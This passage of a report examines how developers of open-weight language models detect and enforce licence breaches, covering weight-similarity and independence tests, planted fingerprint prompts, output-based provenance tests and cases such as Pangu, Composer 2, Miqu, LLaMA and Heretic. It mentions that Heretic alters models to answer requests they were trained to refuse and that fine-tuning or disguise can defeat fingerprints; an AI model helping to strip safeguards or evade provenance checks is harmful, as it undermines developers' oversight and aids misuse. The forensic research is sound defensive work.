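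B's position would be slightly worse if the model were Mistral Large 2. Mistral could add a database claim, because it is an EU company and B copied the files in the EU. The claim would probably fail, since the weights are unlikely to count as a database, but B would have to pay a lawyer to contest it.

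## How a breach can be detected

How easily a licensor can detect a breach depends on where the weights are. Anyone can download and examine weights on a public page. If a company runs them behind a paid service, outsiders see only the answers, and if someone runs them on a private computer, the licensor usually sees nothing. Researchers have developed good tests for tracing a model to the one it was derived from, but many licence terms concern how people use a model, which these tests do not measure.

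### What a licensor can observe

| Setting | What the licensor can examine | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Public repost | The files, the page and the uploader's account | Identical files; missing notices or a false licence label |
| Derivative under another name | Altered weights and the model's description | Statistical resemblance to the original weights |
| Commercial service | Answers, prices and advertising | Telltale answers; proof that the company charges |
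| Private use | Nothing directly | Perhaps a download record, a witness or some text |

A public repost is the easiest breach to prove. When the student in Chicago posts Command A under an MIT label, Cohere can compute a checksum (a short code derived from a file's contents) for her files and for its own. If the codes match, the files do too, and anyone who reads the page can see that the notices are missing. But Cohere first has to find the page. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face. Uploaders may name the parent model in a special field, but nobody checks it, and more than 60% of models document no parent.

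A search by name won't find an EXAONE derivative if its maker has ignored LG's naming rule, so LG would have to compare the weights.

If the suspected breach is a commercial service, Cohere can open an account, pay the fee and send prompts. The price list shows that the operator charges, so Cohere only has to prove which model produces the answers. A former employee or a copyright notice left in the code may identify the model sooner than any statistical test.

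Private use leaves the least evidence of a breach. If an insurer runs Command A on its own servers, Cohere's download records may show that somebody there accepted the terms, but the insurer could have wanted the model for permitted research. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models as one reason for tracing their origins.

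### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. If two models have the same shape, a program can line up their weights and calculate a similarity score. The score is close to 1 for a model and its fine-tuned version, and close to 0 for models trained from different random starting weights. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

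The tool modelDNA reads matching samples from each model's files. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes on a laptop. A test compared 15 models whose publishers had documented the parent with eight candidates each. The tool identified the right parent in all 13 related pairs and reported no false matches in the other 107.

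Zero errors in 107 pairs is a good result but is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%. Even at a 1% error rate, scanning every repository on Hugging Face for descendants of one model would wrongly flag about 29,000 repositories. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make, so modelDNA gives no verdict in doubtful cases.

The tool can also estimate the proportions in which models were merged. In one test, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions. If someone merged EXAONE with two other models, LG could use such an estimate to argue that the result was a derivative under its licence.

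*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) presents a method intended to reconstruct how one model was made from another. Zhang used it to work out that Upstage had built SOLAR-10.7B by stacking the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B on the last 24, which matches Upstage's own account. This broke no licence, because Mistral 7B was under Apache 2.0. Zhang points out that the comparison gives the same result in both directions. An investigator therefore needs other evidence, such as release dates, to tell which model is the original.

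### Testing for independent training

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated models tend to be. Zhu and colleagues instead calculate a p-value, the probability that two independently trained models would resemble each other at least as strongly as the pair being tested.

The test by Zhu and colleagues relies on the fact that the internal units of a neural network have no natural order. Shuffling the units, along with their connections, gives a model that behaves identically. If two models began training from separate random starting points, unit 50 in one has no more in common with unit 50 in the other than with unit 900. A derived model keeps its parent's order, so its units line up with the parent's. The test makes many shuffled versions of one model and checks whether the real version resembles the other model more than the shuffled ones do. With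 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 100. Zhu and colleagues also found a faster calculation that can give far smaller p-values.

The test detected all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture. One of the related models, Llemma, had received further training on 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words) after Llama 2, more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

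To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two nearly identical models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Across four tests at four stages of training, the lowest p-value was 0.027. Sixteen results will often include one that low by chance, so a licensor should not accuse anyone based on the usual 5% threshold. It can use a much stricter threshold because the p-values for truly related models were practically zero.

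This version of the test assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the copy. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version that also works across different architectures, though it no longer gives an exact p-value. It also separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 independent ones.

Neither version treats a distilled model as related to its teacher, so comparing weights would not reveal a breach of LG's ban on using EXAONE's answers to train competing models.

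### Planted prompts

A licensor can't examine the weights of a suspect model that runs behind a commercial service, but it can prepare a test before releasing its own model. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a method in which the developer writes a list of unusual prompts, each with a secret answer, fine-tunes the model to give those answers, and later sends the prompts to the suspect service.

In a similar case from June 2024, according to Zhang, investigators linked the Llama3-V model to the Chinese model MiniCPM using rare oracle bone inscriptions, an early form of Chinese writing. They used the inscriptions as prompts, and the answers were the modern characters. Because those answers were correct, another model trained on the same inscriptions might also have given them. An arbitrary answer, such as a random string of characters, is stronger evidence.

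Suppose Cohere had planted ten prompts in Command A and now tries them on the customer service tool sold by B, the company in Hamburg. Assume that an unrelated model gives each keyed answer with probability 1%, independently of the others. There are 252 ways to pick which five of the ten prompts match, so the probability of exactly five matches is

252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 2.40 in 100 million.

The probability of six or more matches adds very little, so the probability of at least five is about one in 41 million. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions, so it is less conclusive than it looks.

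| Assumption about unrelated models | Chance of at least 5 matches in 10 |
|---|---|
| Each answer has probability 1%, independently | 2.4 in 100 million |
| Each answer has probability 10%, independently | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| As in the first row, but 1 model in 1,000 has seen the list and gives each answer with probability 50% | 6 in 10,000 |
| A model gives either all ten answers or none, with probability 1% for all ten | 1 in 100 |

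The third case is the most worrying, because Cohere could easily miss it. The average probability of a match barely rises, from 1% to about 1.05%, yet a false alarm becomes about 26,000 times more likely. An unrelated model could learn the answers if somebody published the list, or if its developer trained it on text that Command A had written. Prompts that resemble each other cause a similar problem, because a model that happens to get one right will probably get the others right too. Cohere must also fix the ten prompts in advance, because the calculation would be invalid if it tried a thousand and reported the ten best.

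Different models often respond alike to ordinary prompts. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the first token of various models' answers with the most common first token from DeepSeek-V3. Mistral 7B matched it 53% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B 86%. Some models that DeepSeek had trained on its own models' answers matched less often than Qwen3, between 77% and 85% of the time. Planted prompts avoid most of this overlap if the keyed answers are strange enough, but a licensor should still measure how often many unrelated models give those answers instead of assuming a rate of 1%.

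*CTCC* (2025) describes a fingerprint whose trigger is spread over several turns of a conversation. It reports no activations in models without the fingerprint, compared with false activation rates of 2.4% and up to 10% for two earlier methods. Accidental activations annoy users and may reveal the fingerprint.

The developer has to plant the prompts before it releases the weights, so the method can't help with copies already in circulation. The developer also needs many prompts, because each becomes less useful once revealed in a dispute, when others can train their models to give the answer or avoid it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that planted behaviour can survive fine-tuning if the prompt that triggers it stays secret, but that most earlier experiments planted only a few such prompts.

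### Tests that need only a model's answers

A licensor that put no hidden marker in its model can still test for copying by comparing the ordinary answers of different models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a hypothetical start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and claims to have trained its own, to get around the licence. The paper's test sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, the model it may derive from and several unrelated control models, then compares the first token of each answer.

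For example, B's tool might agree with Command A on 620 of 1,000 prompts. If it agrees with the closest control model on only 480, the gap is far too large to be chance, and the tool probably derives from Command A. If it agrees with a control on 610, the gap could be chance, and the test would not support a claim by Cohere. The result depends heavily on which controls are chosen, because models trained on similar data can resemble each other without being related.

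Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. It found 80 to 90% of the derived models. Its precision was 90 to 95%, so 5 to 10% of the models it flagged were not derived. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than Command A+ or Mistral Large 4 has. Precision would fall if a smaller share of the tested models were derived, as is likely when a licensor checks services more or less at random. A positive result could justify a letter asking B which model it uses, but it would be weak evidence for a lawsuit.

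*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence to a developer that has kept records of its training. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a model retains slightly more of what it saw late in training than of what it saw early. A derived model inherits this pattern, but an unrelated model should not show it, even if it trained on the same texts, because the developer's order was random.

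The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 texts, which is only one standard error from zero, but would almost never produce it over a million texts, where it is ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of about 1 in 100 million or lower for all but six. The test works best if the service reveals the probability of each token, but the researchers could also estimate these probabilities from the text of the answers alone.

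Cohere could run this test privately. To convince a court, it would probably have to disclose at least part of its training data and the order in which the model was trained on it, and developers are reluctant to do that while authors and publishers are suing them. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing a harmless portion, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

Later modification can weaken any of these fingerprints. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning or deliberate disguise may prevent their test from identifying a model's parent, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. However, disguising a model can also damage it. The three models that came closest to evading the training-order test were much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text. Someone who steals a model for its quality will want to avoid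 that damage.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model it said it had trained from scratch. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the weights vary within four parts of each layer, which gives four curves per model from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, with an average of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also matched models to their known parents, including one that Alibaba had converted from an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. Yoon and colleagues suspected that Pangu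 was made by the same kind of conversion.

zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, reported that Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". ETO's news digest *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) also reported a former employee's claim that Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged drawing on other open-source code. That could explain the copyright notice, because a company can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing its weights.

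The correlation was strong enough to justify an investigation but not to prove copying. Twelve models are a small sample for judging what is normal, and correlations within the Qwen family itself reached 0.9. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) later compared several methods and found that the HonestAGI test, which Zhang abbreviates as PDF, gave high scores even to models of independent origin.

Nobody publicly settled the origin of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat its calculations. A 2026 revision of Zhang's paper lists Pangu Pro MoE among models of unclear origin. Huawei could have offered better evidence by letting an independent expert inspect its training logs and early versions of the model.

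Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, so Huawei was free to modify it and sell the result if it kept the required notices. Proof that Huawei had copied the model to make Pangu would therefore not have shown a serious breach of licence. The allegation mattered mostly because Huawei claimed to have trained Pangu itself. If Pangu had instead been derived from Command R, which has a non-commercial licence, the same evidence would have suggested unlicensed commercial use.

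### From a model's origin to its use

Proof of a model's origin is most useful when the licence restricts distribution or hosting. If TII can show that a cloud company's paid service runs Falcon-180B, and TII never gave the company permission, it needs little other evidence of a breach. Cohere would also need little more against B, because B's price list shows that its use is commercial.

A fingerprint is much less useful for terms that depend on purpose or circumstances. No test of the model could show when the hotel software firm's permitted trial of Codestral turned into forbidden everyday use. Mistral would need an employee's testimony or the server's logs. To enforce the revenue limit in Devstral 2's licence, it would need the company's revenue figures.

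Rules on harmful use are the hardest to check, because a fraudster can run the model privately and release only the text. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to trace text to a model without access to the model. One of their tests, which looks for phrases from the training data, needed 6.4 million tokens from an unmodified model to reach a median p-value of 0.002. With 640,000 tokens, the median was 0.3, which is no evidence that the text came from the model. They concluded that the test could not identify the source of short texts such as social media posts, though it might estimate how much of a whole platform's text came from a given model.

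Another of their tests needs only a few hundred tokens, about the length of a phishing e-mail, but the developer has to repeat part of the model's training several times. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but in a quarter of trials it was 0.06 or higher. In experiments with much smaller models, the test lost its power after moderate fine-tuning. Even from a clear result, Cohere would learn only that Command A had probably generated the e-mail, and would still have to find out who sent it.

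## What licensors have done about breaches

Cohere, LG, Mistral and TII have no public record of enforcing the licences on their open weights. Web searches up to December 2026, in English and for LG also in Korean, found no lawsuit, takedown notice, terminated licence or public accusation by any of the four. Such searches would miss a lawyer's letter that led to a quiet payment, or an arbitration in Seoul between LG and a user, since arbitration is normally private.

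In 2023, Meta had GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, take down hundreds of pages connected with its first Llama model. No court appears to have decided whether anyone broke a licence on open model weights.

### What the four developers do instead

Cohere answers questions about its licences and refers people to its sales team. On Hugging Face, a user asked whether the non-commercial licence on one of its models ruled out only commercial hosting or also commercial use of the model's outputs (mrfakename, in *Question*). Cohere's staff replied that it ruled out both, and gave an e-mail address for anyone who wanted an exception. That reading goes further than the Creative Commons text. The reply probably stopped some people from using the outputs commercially, but Cohere has more reason to worry about people who use a model without asking.

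LG has sold some companies permission to use EXAONE commercially. FriendliAI hosts the model, and LG also made an agreement with Nota AI, which compresses models to run on smaller devices. The agreement lets Nota AI build EXAONE into its products for transport and industrial safety, according to *Nota AI Signs EXAONE Commercialization Partnership with LG AI Research*.

Mistral's Research License seems to have had some effect even though Mistral is not known to have threatened anyone over it. ProdeusUnity complained in *Not MRL again :(* that the licence kept fine-tuned versions of Mistral's models off hosting services such as featherless.ai, where many people wanted them. If the complaint is accurate, at least one hosting company was turning away customers to comply with the licence.

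TII has had the least to enforce, since it dropped the Falcon-40B royalty before anyone was likely to owe it money. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* explains that the hosting rule for Falcon-180B covers "shared instances or managed services". A breach of that rule would be easy to spot, because hosting companies advertise the models they offer. TII's silence about breaches could mean that hosts asked permission first, or that few of them wanted to run such a large model.

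### Moonshot congratulates Cursor

The mildest response to a suspected breach came from Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi without needing a model fingerprint. When they pressed the company to explain, it confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)).

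Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence that allows commercial use. The added clause, quoted in cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its user interface. Cursor had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue by late 2025, or over $80 million a month, but its interface showed only "Composer 2".

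Dataconomy reports that Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi in the launch post. His colleague Lee Robinson said the company was following the licence and that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model had gone into the Kimi base. That share doesn't affect whether the clause applies, because it covers derivative works without setting a minimum.

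The dispute was over within days. In a statement on 20 March, reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

Mentioning Kimi in a blog post would not satisfy a clause about the user interface. Moonshot's statement is nevertheless consistent with two explanations. Cursor may never have been in breach if Fireworks had a separate agreement with Moonshot that set different terms. Moonshot may equally have decided, once the story was out, that having a famous customer mattered more than enforcing the clause.

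Moonshot's next major licence, for Kimi K3 (released in July 2026), requires some users to sign an agreement with the company before any commercial use, according to Willison. Moonshot can identify its large users from these agreements, whereas under the K2.5 clause it had to notice when a product left out the required name. Moonshot has not linked the change to Cursor.

### Mistral's reply to the Miqu leak

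In late January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted a link to it on the message board 4chan the same day. The model did so well in users' tests that people guessed it came from Mistral, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days, on 31 January (TechBriefly (2024)). He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and described the model as an old one that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. He didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the files. He commented on the page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

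Hugging Face users also had other copies. On 7 February someone reported one of them as stolen (BarraHome, in *Ethical issue(s)*) but closed the report the same day, and the copy stayed up.

The leaked model was private, so none of Mistral's public licences applied. The customer's employee had presumably broken a confidentiality agreement, but the people who downloaded the files from 4chan had not agreed to any terms. Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, which may have let Mistral identify the customer. Mistral has not said whether it took action against the customer.

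Mistral's decision not to seek a takedown made commercial sense. A takedown would not have recovered the copies already downloaded, and the leak had given the company free publicity for an outdated product. The decision would have been harder if the leaked model had been its best current one.

### Meta's takedown notice for LLaMA

Meta released LLaMA, its first Llama model, on 24 February 2023, and gave the weights only to approved researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights on 4chan as a torrent. Copies soon appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

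One of these requests is public. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, the company OpSec Online wrote to GitHub on Meta's behalf about a repository (a project page with its files) named llama-dl, which helped people download the weights. The notice from Meta (2023) asserted that Meta owned the copyright and had not authorised the use, but it did not cite the non-commercial licence. Relying on copyright let Meta act without showing that the repository's owner had accepted its terms.

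GitHub acted by the next day. Meta believed that most copies of the repository infringed its rights as much as the original did, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

GitHub soon restored llama-dl after its owner sent a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, written about a year after the leak, found no sign that Meta had taken the matter further. To do so, Meta would have had to ask a court to rule on whether LLaMA was protected by copyright at all. It could have lost, and it was already facing copyright claims from writers over its training data.

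GitHub could not have stopped the leak, because the model was also shared through torrents, which have no single host to receive a notice. CyberScoop reported in March 2023 that several torrents made the model easy to get. In June, eleven weeks after the notice to GitHub, two US senators wrote to Meta that LLaMA was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The following month, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

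### Meta's notice to Heretic

A more recent notice from Meta had a more lasting effect. Heretic is free software that alters a model so that it answers requests it was trained to refuse. Its developers had also published models altered this way. In 2026 a company acting for Meta sent them a legal notice. They announced sarcastically that they were "recanting" and removed every Llama derivative from the repositories they controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's Reddit post.

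The summary does not give Meta's legal grounds. Meta may have objected to the removal of the safeguards, or to something more ordinary, such as the use of the Llama name. If it objected to the removal of the safeguards, this is a rare case of a licensor acting on safety rather than revenue.

The notice covered the finished models but not the method, so anyone with the Heretic software and a copy of Llama can still make the same change. The project copied its code to a German site and began working on ways to keep its other models available without depending on any one host.

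### What a hosting site can do

GitHub and Hugging Face are American companies that can remove a repository or block access to it. The usual legal route is a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that protects websites from liability for their users' infringements if they remove material when a copyright owner complains.

Suppose Cohere finds Command A on GitHub under an MIT label. It sends GitHub a notice that identifies its work and the offending page. GitHub checks that the notice is complete and takes the page down, without judging who is right. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, GitHub restores the page within 10 to 14 days unless Cohere tells GitHub it has sued, according to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*. The DMCA also lets uploaders on Hugging Face send counter-notices.

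A licensor can therefore get an upload removed quickly if the uploader doesn't object. Many uploaders won't object, because a counter-notice requires them to give their name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a court. An uploader who does object can force the licensor to choose between suing and giving up, as happened with llama-dl.

The DMCA takedown procedure covers only copyright. Mistral AI wrote its Research License to apply to anyone who uses the model, "regardless of the source" of their copy. Mistral can quote that clause to someone who reposts Mistral Large 2, but to send a DMCA notice it must still believe that it owns a copyright in the weights. A notice is also useless against a fraudster who runs a model privately, because there is no page to remove.

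GitHub takes down a very small share of its repositories. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024) reports that GitHub took down 8,268 of just under 40 million repositories in 2015, or about 1 in 4,800. In 2023 it took down 20,517, but by then it had more than ten times as many repositories, so the share was less than 1 in 19,000. These figures cover everything on GitHub, mostly ordinary code, and don't count model weights separately. If GitHub counted every repository in the llama-dl network, Meta's single notice accounted for about 2% of the 2023 total.

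A site can also remove a model under its own rules, whoever owns the copyright. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from 4chan's politics board, although no licensor had complained about a breach. For harmful models this power is more useful than the DMCA because the site doesn't need to establish who owns the weights, but the site can't remove copies hosted elsewhere.

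### The nearest lawsuit

The court case most like a dispute over a model licence is about a data licence. Fastcase, an American legal publisher, licensed its database of court decisions to Alexi, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The licence limited Alexi to an agreed purpose and barred it from selling or distributing the data. Fastcase alleges that Alexi later used the database, without giving notice or asking for new terms, to train and run a public research product that competed with Fastcase's own. Before the suit, Alexi reportedly denied any breach (Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025)).

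Fastcase's claim resembles one that LG might bring over its ban on competing models. But Fastcase knew who had its data, because Alexi had signed a contract for it. It could also see the suspected breach in a product on public sale, and it was losing business to that product. LG would be in a similar position against Nota AI, which has also signed an agreement, but in a much weaker position against a stranger who downloaded a reposted copy of EXAONE.

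### How programmers enforced the GPL

Free software shows that a licence on files anyone can download can still be enforced. The GNU General Public License (GPL) lets anyone use, change and sell a program, but those who distribute it must include the licence and offer the source code, the human-readable text of the program. Companies that build the software into devices sometimes leave both out.

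Harald Welte, a German programmer, helped write networking code in the Linux operating system. In 2004 he found that code in a wireless router sold by the Dutch company Sitecom, without the licence text or an offer of source code. A Munich court ordered Sitecom to stop distributing the software unless it complied with the code's licence, the GPL. In 2010 a federal court in New York went further against Westinghouse Digital Electronics, whose televisions contained a GPL program called BusyBox. The court barred the company, which had stopped defending itself, from distributing the program, awarded $90,000 in damages and ordered it to hand over its remaining sets.

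Some cases take years. The French software company Entr'Ouvert sued the telecoms company Orange in 2011 over a GPL program that Orange had used in a government website, and won substantial damages on appeal only in 2024.

The table compares the conditions that made these cases possible with the position of a developer that publishes weights.

| Condition | GPL software | Open model weights |
|---|---|---|
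| The claimant owns a copyright | Yes, because people wrote the code | Unsettled, and doubtful in the United States |
| The offender is easy to identify | Usually a company with a product in shops | True of hosting companies and product makers, but not of anonymous uploaders or private users |
| Evidence is easy to get | An investigator buys the device and examines its software | Easy for public files; a paid service shows only its answers |
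| The offender can fix the breach cheaply | Publish the source code and the licence | Cheap for a missing name or notice; a non-commercial term means paying or stopping |
| Somebody wants to bring the case | Programmers and non-profit groups that want the source code released | Usually only the developer, which may prefer to win the offender as a customer |

Kimi's naming rule meets most of these conditions. Cursor was a well-known company, its interface was public, and it could have added the name in an afternoon. If Moonshot had insisted, Cursor would probably have complied without a lawsuit. The hosting limits on Falcon-180B and Mistral Large 4 also apply to companies that are easy to find, though a host that won't pay would have to withdraw the model.

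Rules on harmful use meet almost none of the conditions for enforcement. A person who uses Command A for phishing hides their name and the model, and Cohere would gain no revenue from pursuing them. Volunteers who cared about the rule itself have helped enforce the GPL, but no comparable group has taken up AI developers' use policies. Such a group would also need the developer's cooperation, because the developer holds whatever rights there are.

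### Two explanations for the thin record

Licensors may simply not enforce their terms. Alternatively, most commercial users may comply, or pay quietly when a licensor writes to them.

The absence of lawsuits does little to decide between these explanations, because even a licensor that took breaches seriously would rarely gain by suing. Suppose a company owes Cohere $100,000 for two years of unlicensed use of Command A. If a lawsuit costs $300,000 and has a 40% chance of recovering the money, Cohere loses $260,000 on average. It also risks a ruling that its weights have no copyright, which would weaken every other licence it sells. A letter demanding payment might cost $1,000. If one recipient in ten pays the $100,000, each letter makes an average profit of $9,000.

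A sensible licensor would therefore send letters and almost never sue. Letters that succeed stay private, because a company that has paid for past unlicensed use has no reason to announce it. The notice to Heretic became known only because its recipients announced it.

Some evidence suggests that companies that host models comply with the licences. LG has found paying partners, and users of Mistral's models complained that hosts would not carry them. When Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights, seven companies were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). This may mean that Moonshot had signed agreements with them in advance and taken a share of the revenue, but the evidence is weak because hosts also copy one another's prices.

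There is hardly any evidence on whether companies comply with these licences when they use models internally, because an undetected breach can look the same as compliance. If the hotel software firm kept running Codestral after its trial, for example, Mistral probably never found out.

Private deals can't explain the lack of known action against people who use the weights for harm, because a fraudster does not buy a licence for fraud or negotiate a settlement. Either developers cannot find these people or developers leave the matter to the police, who have better powers and don't need to prove that anyone owns the weights.

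An audit could test the two explanations for commercial services. A researcher could take 500 paid AI services at random, use the methods for tracing a model's origin to find those that appear to run Cohere's non-commercial models, and ask Cohere which of them have a licence. If the researcher found 20 such services and 18 had a licence, most users would be complying. If only three had one, the researcher could tell Cohere about the other 17 and check them again after six months. It would suggest that Cohere enforces its terms once it knows of a breach if services had bought a licence or changed models by then. If all 17 were still running the models without a licence, Cohere probably doesn't enforce its terms even when it knows of a breach.

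Evidence about internal use would have to come from the licensors themselves, such as how many letters they send each year and how many licences they sell to companies that had already downloaded the weights. Cohere could count those sales fairly easily, because it collects contact details from everyone who downloads Command A through the gate. A sale soon after a download suggests that the company was honestly trying out the model, while a sale two years later, following a letter, suggests a settlement.

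## Whether licence terms deter misuse

A licence can prevent misuse without a lawsuit if people obey it. Companies have something to lose by breaking one, and some seem to comply. There is no good evidence that a licence term has ever stopped someone who wanted to do harm, and in the best-known cases people misused models even though a term forbade it. By late 2026, someone who wanted to do harm could also get a strong model whose licence didn't prohibit harmful use.

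### A simple model of deterrence

Suppose a user is choosing between a restricted model and the best permissively licensed one. Using the restricted model in breach of its licence pays if

v > p × q × s + r

where

- *v* is how much more the restricted model is worth to the user than the best permissively licensed one
- *p* is the chance that the licensor detects the breach
- *q* is the chance that a detected breach leads to a sanction
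- *s* is the size of the sanction
- *r* is the cost that comes without a lawsuit, for example when an investor's lawyers find the model in a firm's product and the investor offers less money.

The figures in the next two examples are invented.

The hotel software firm wants to build a paid product on Command A without buying a licence from Cohere. It would earn $400,000 more than with the best permissively licensed model. The firm puts the chance of detection at 20%, the chance of a sanction after that at 50%, and the sanction at $2 million. It also expects to lose $300,000 when its next investor reviews the product. The total is

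0.2 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 + $300,000 = $500,000,

so the firm complies. The legal threat contributes only $200,000 of this, which would not be enough without the investor. The investor's review would not be enough alone either. If the firm noticed that Cohere has no public record of suing anyone and cut its estimate of *q* from 50% to 5%, the total would fall to $320,000 and the breach would pay.

An anonymous fraudster can earn $5,000 more by writing his e-mails with Command A. He has no investors, and he runs the model on his own computer. His expected cost is

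0.01 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $50,

so he goes ahead. To deter him by the size of the sanction alone, Cohere would have to threaten him with $5 million, which he could never pay. He already risks prison for fraud, and the licence adds $50 to that.

The deterrence model predicts only whether someone will break a particular licence. A fraudster who obeys Cohere's licence by switching to another AI model still commits the fraud. The deterrence model also assumes that users know the licence terms and take them into account, which many apparently don't.

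### How terms disappear downstream

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models from Hugging Face, where developers publish them, into the software that uses them. They collected data on 1.6 million models up to April 2025 and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes". They then searched GitHub for Python files that named one of these models, and used a program to check that the code loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They found about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models, and compared each project's licence with the licence of each model it used.

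Of 362,424 pairs of a model and a project that used it, 35.5% had conflicting licences. Licences written specially for AI models, which often restrict use, carried over to the project in only 0.4% of cases, and non-commercial licences in 6.7%. Most of the projects instead had a permissive licence, such as MIT.

The 35.5% is the share of model-project pairs counted as having conflicting licences, not the share of programmers who break a licence. A GitHub project normally contains code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, not the weights themselves, and its author is free to put an MIT licence on that code. Jewitt and colleagues count this as a conflict when the model has an AI licence, because many such licences require applications to pass on their terms. It is debatable whether publishing a few lines of code that download a model triggers that duty. The rate also depends heavily on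 this one rule. Pairs in which the model had an AI licence and the project a permissive one made up 84.9% of all conflicts, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Conflicts appeared in 3.2% of pairs under a set of compatibility rules from the European Commission, and in 1.1% under a set from an earlier study.

The model's licence seems to have made little difference to which licence programmers chose for their own projects. Of the projects built on permissively licensed models, 91.9% had permissive licences, compared with 91.1% of all the projects. Programmers probably pick an MIT or Apache licence out of habit, without looking at the model's terms.

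Programmers also neglect terms that take little effort to follow. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) studied supply chains in which everything had a permissive licence, so programmers had little more to do than keep the original notices. Among applications built on a model that came with a complete notice, only 5.75% kept it, though 74.2% of the applications had the full licence text and copyright notice for their own code. These programmers knew how to document a licence and gained nothing by leaving out the model's notice. A bigger threat of legal action would not change much here, because they weren't considering legal risk when they left it out.

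*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 320,065 links between a parent model on Hugging Face and a model derived from it. The licence differed in 15% of them, or about 48,000 cases. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones or to "copyleft" licences, which require people who share a modified version to use the same terms. When Google's Gemma still had a licence with use restrictions, people who changed the licence on a model derived from it most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT.

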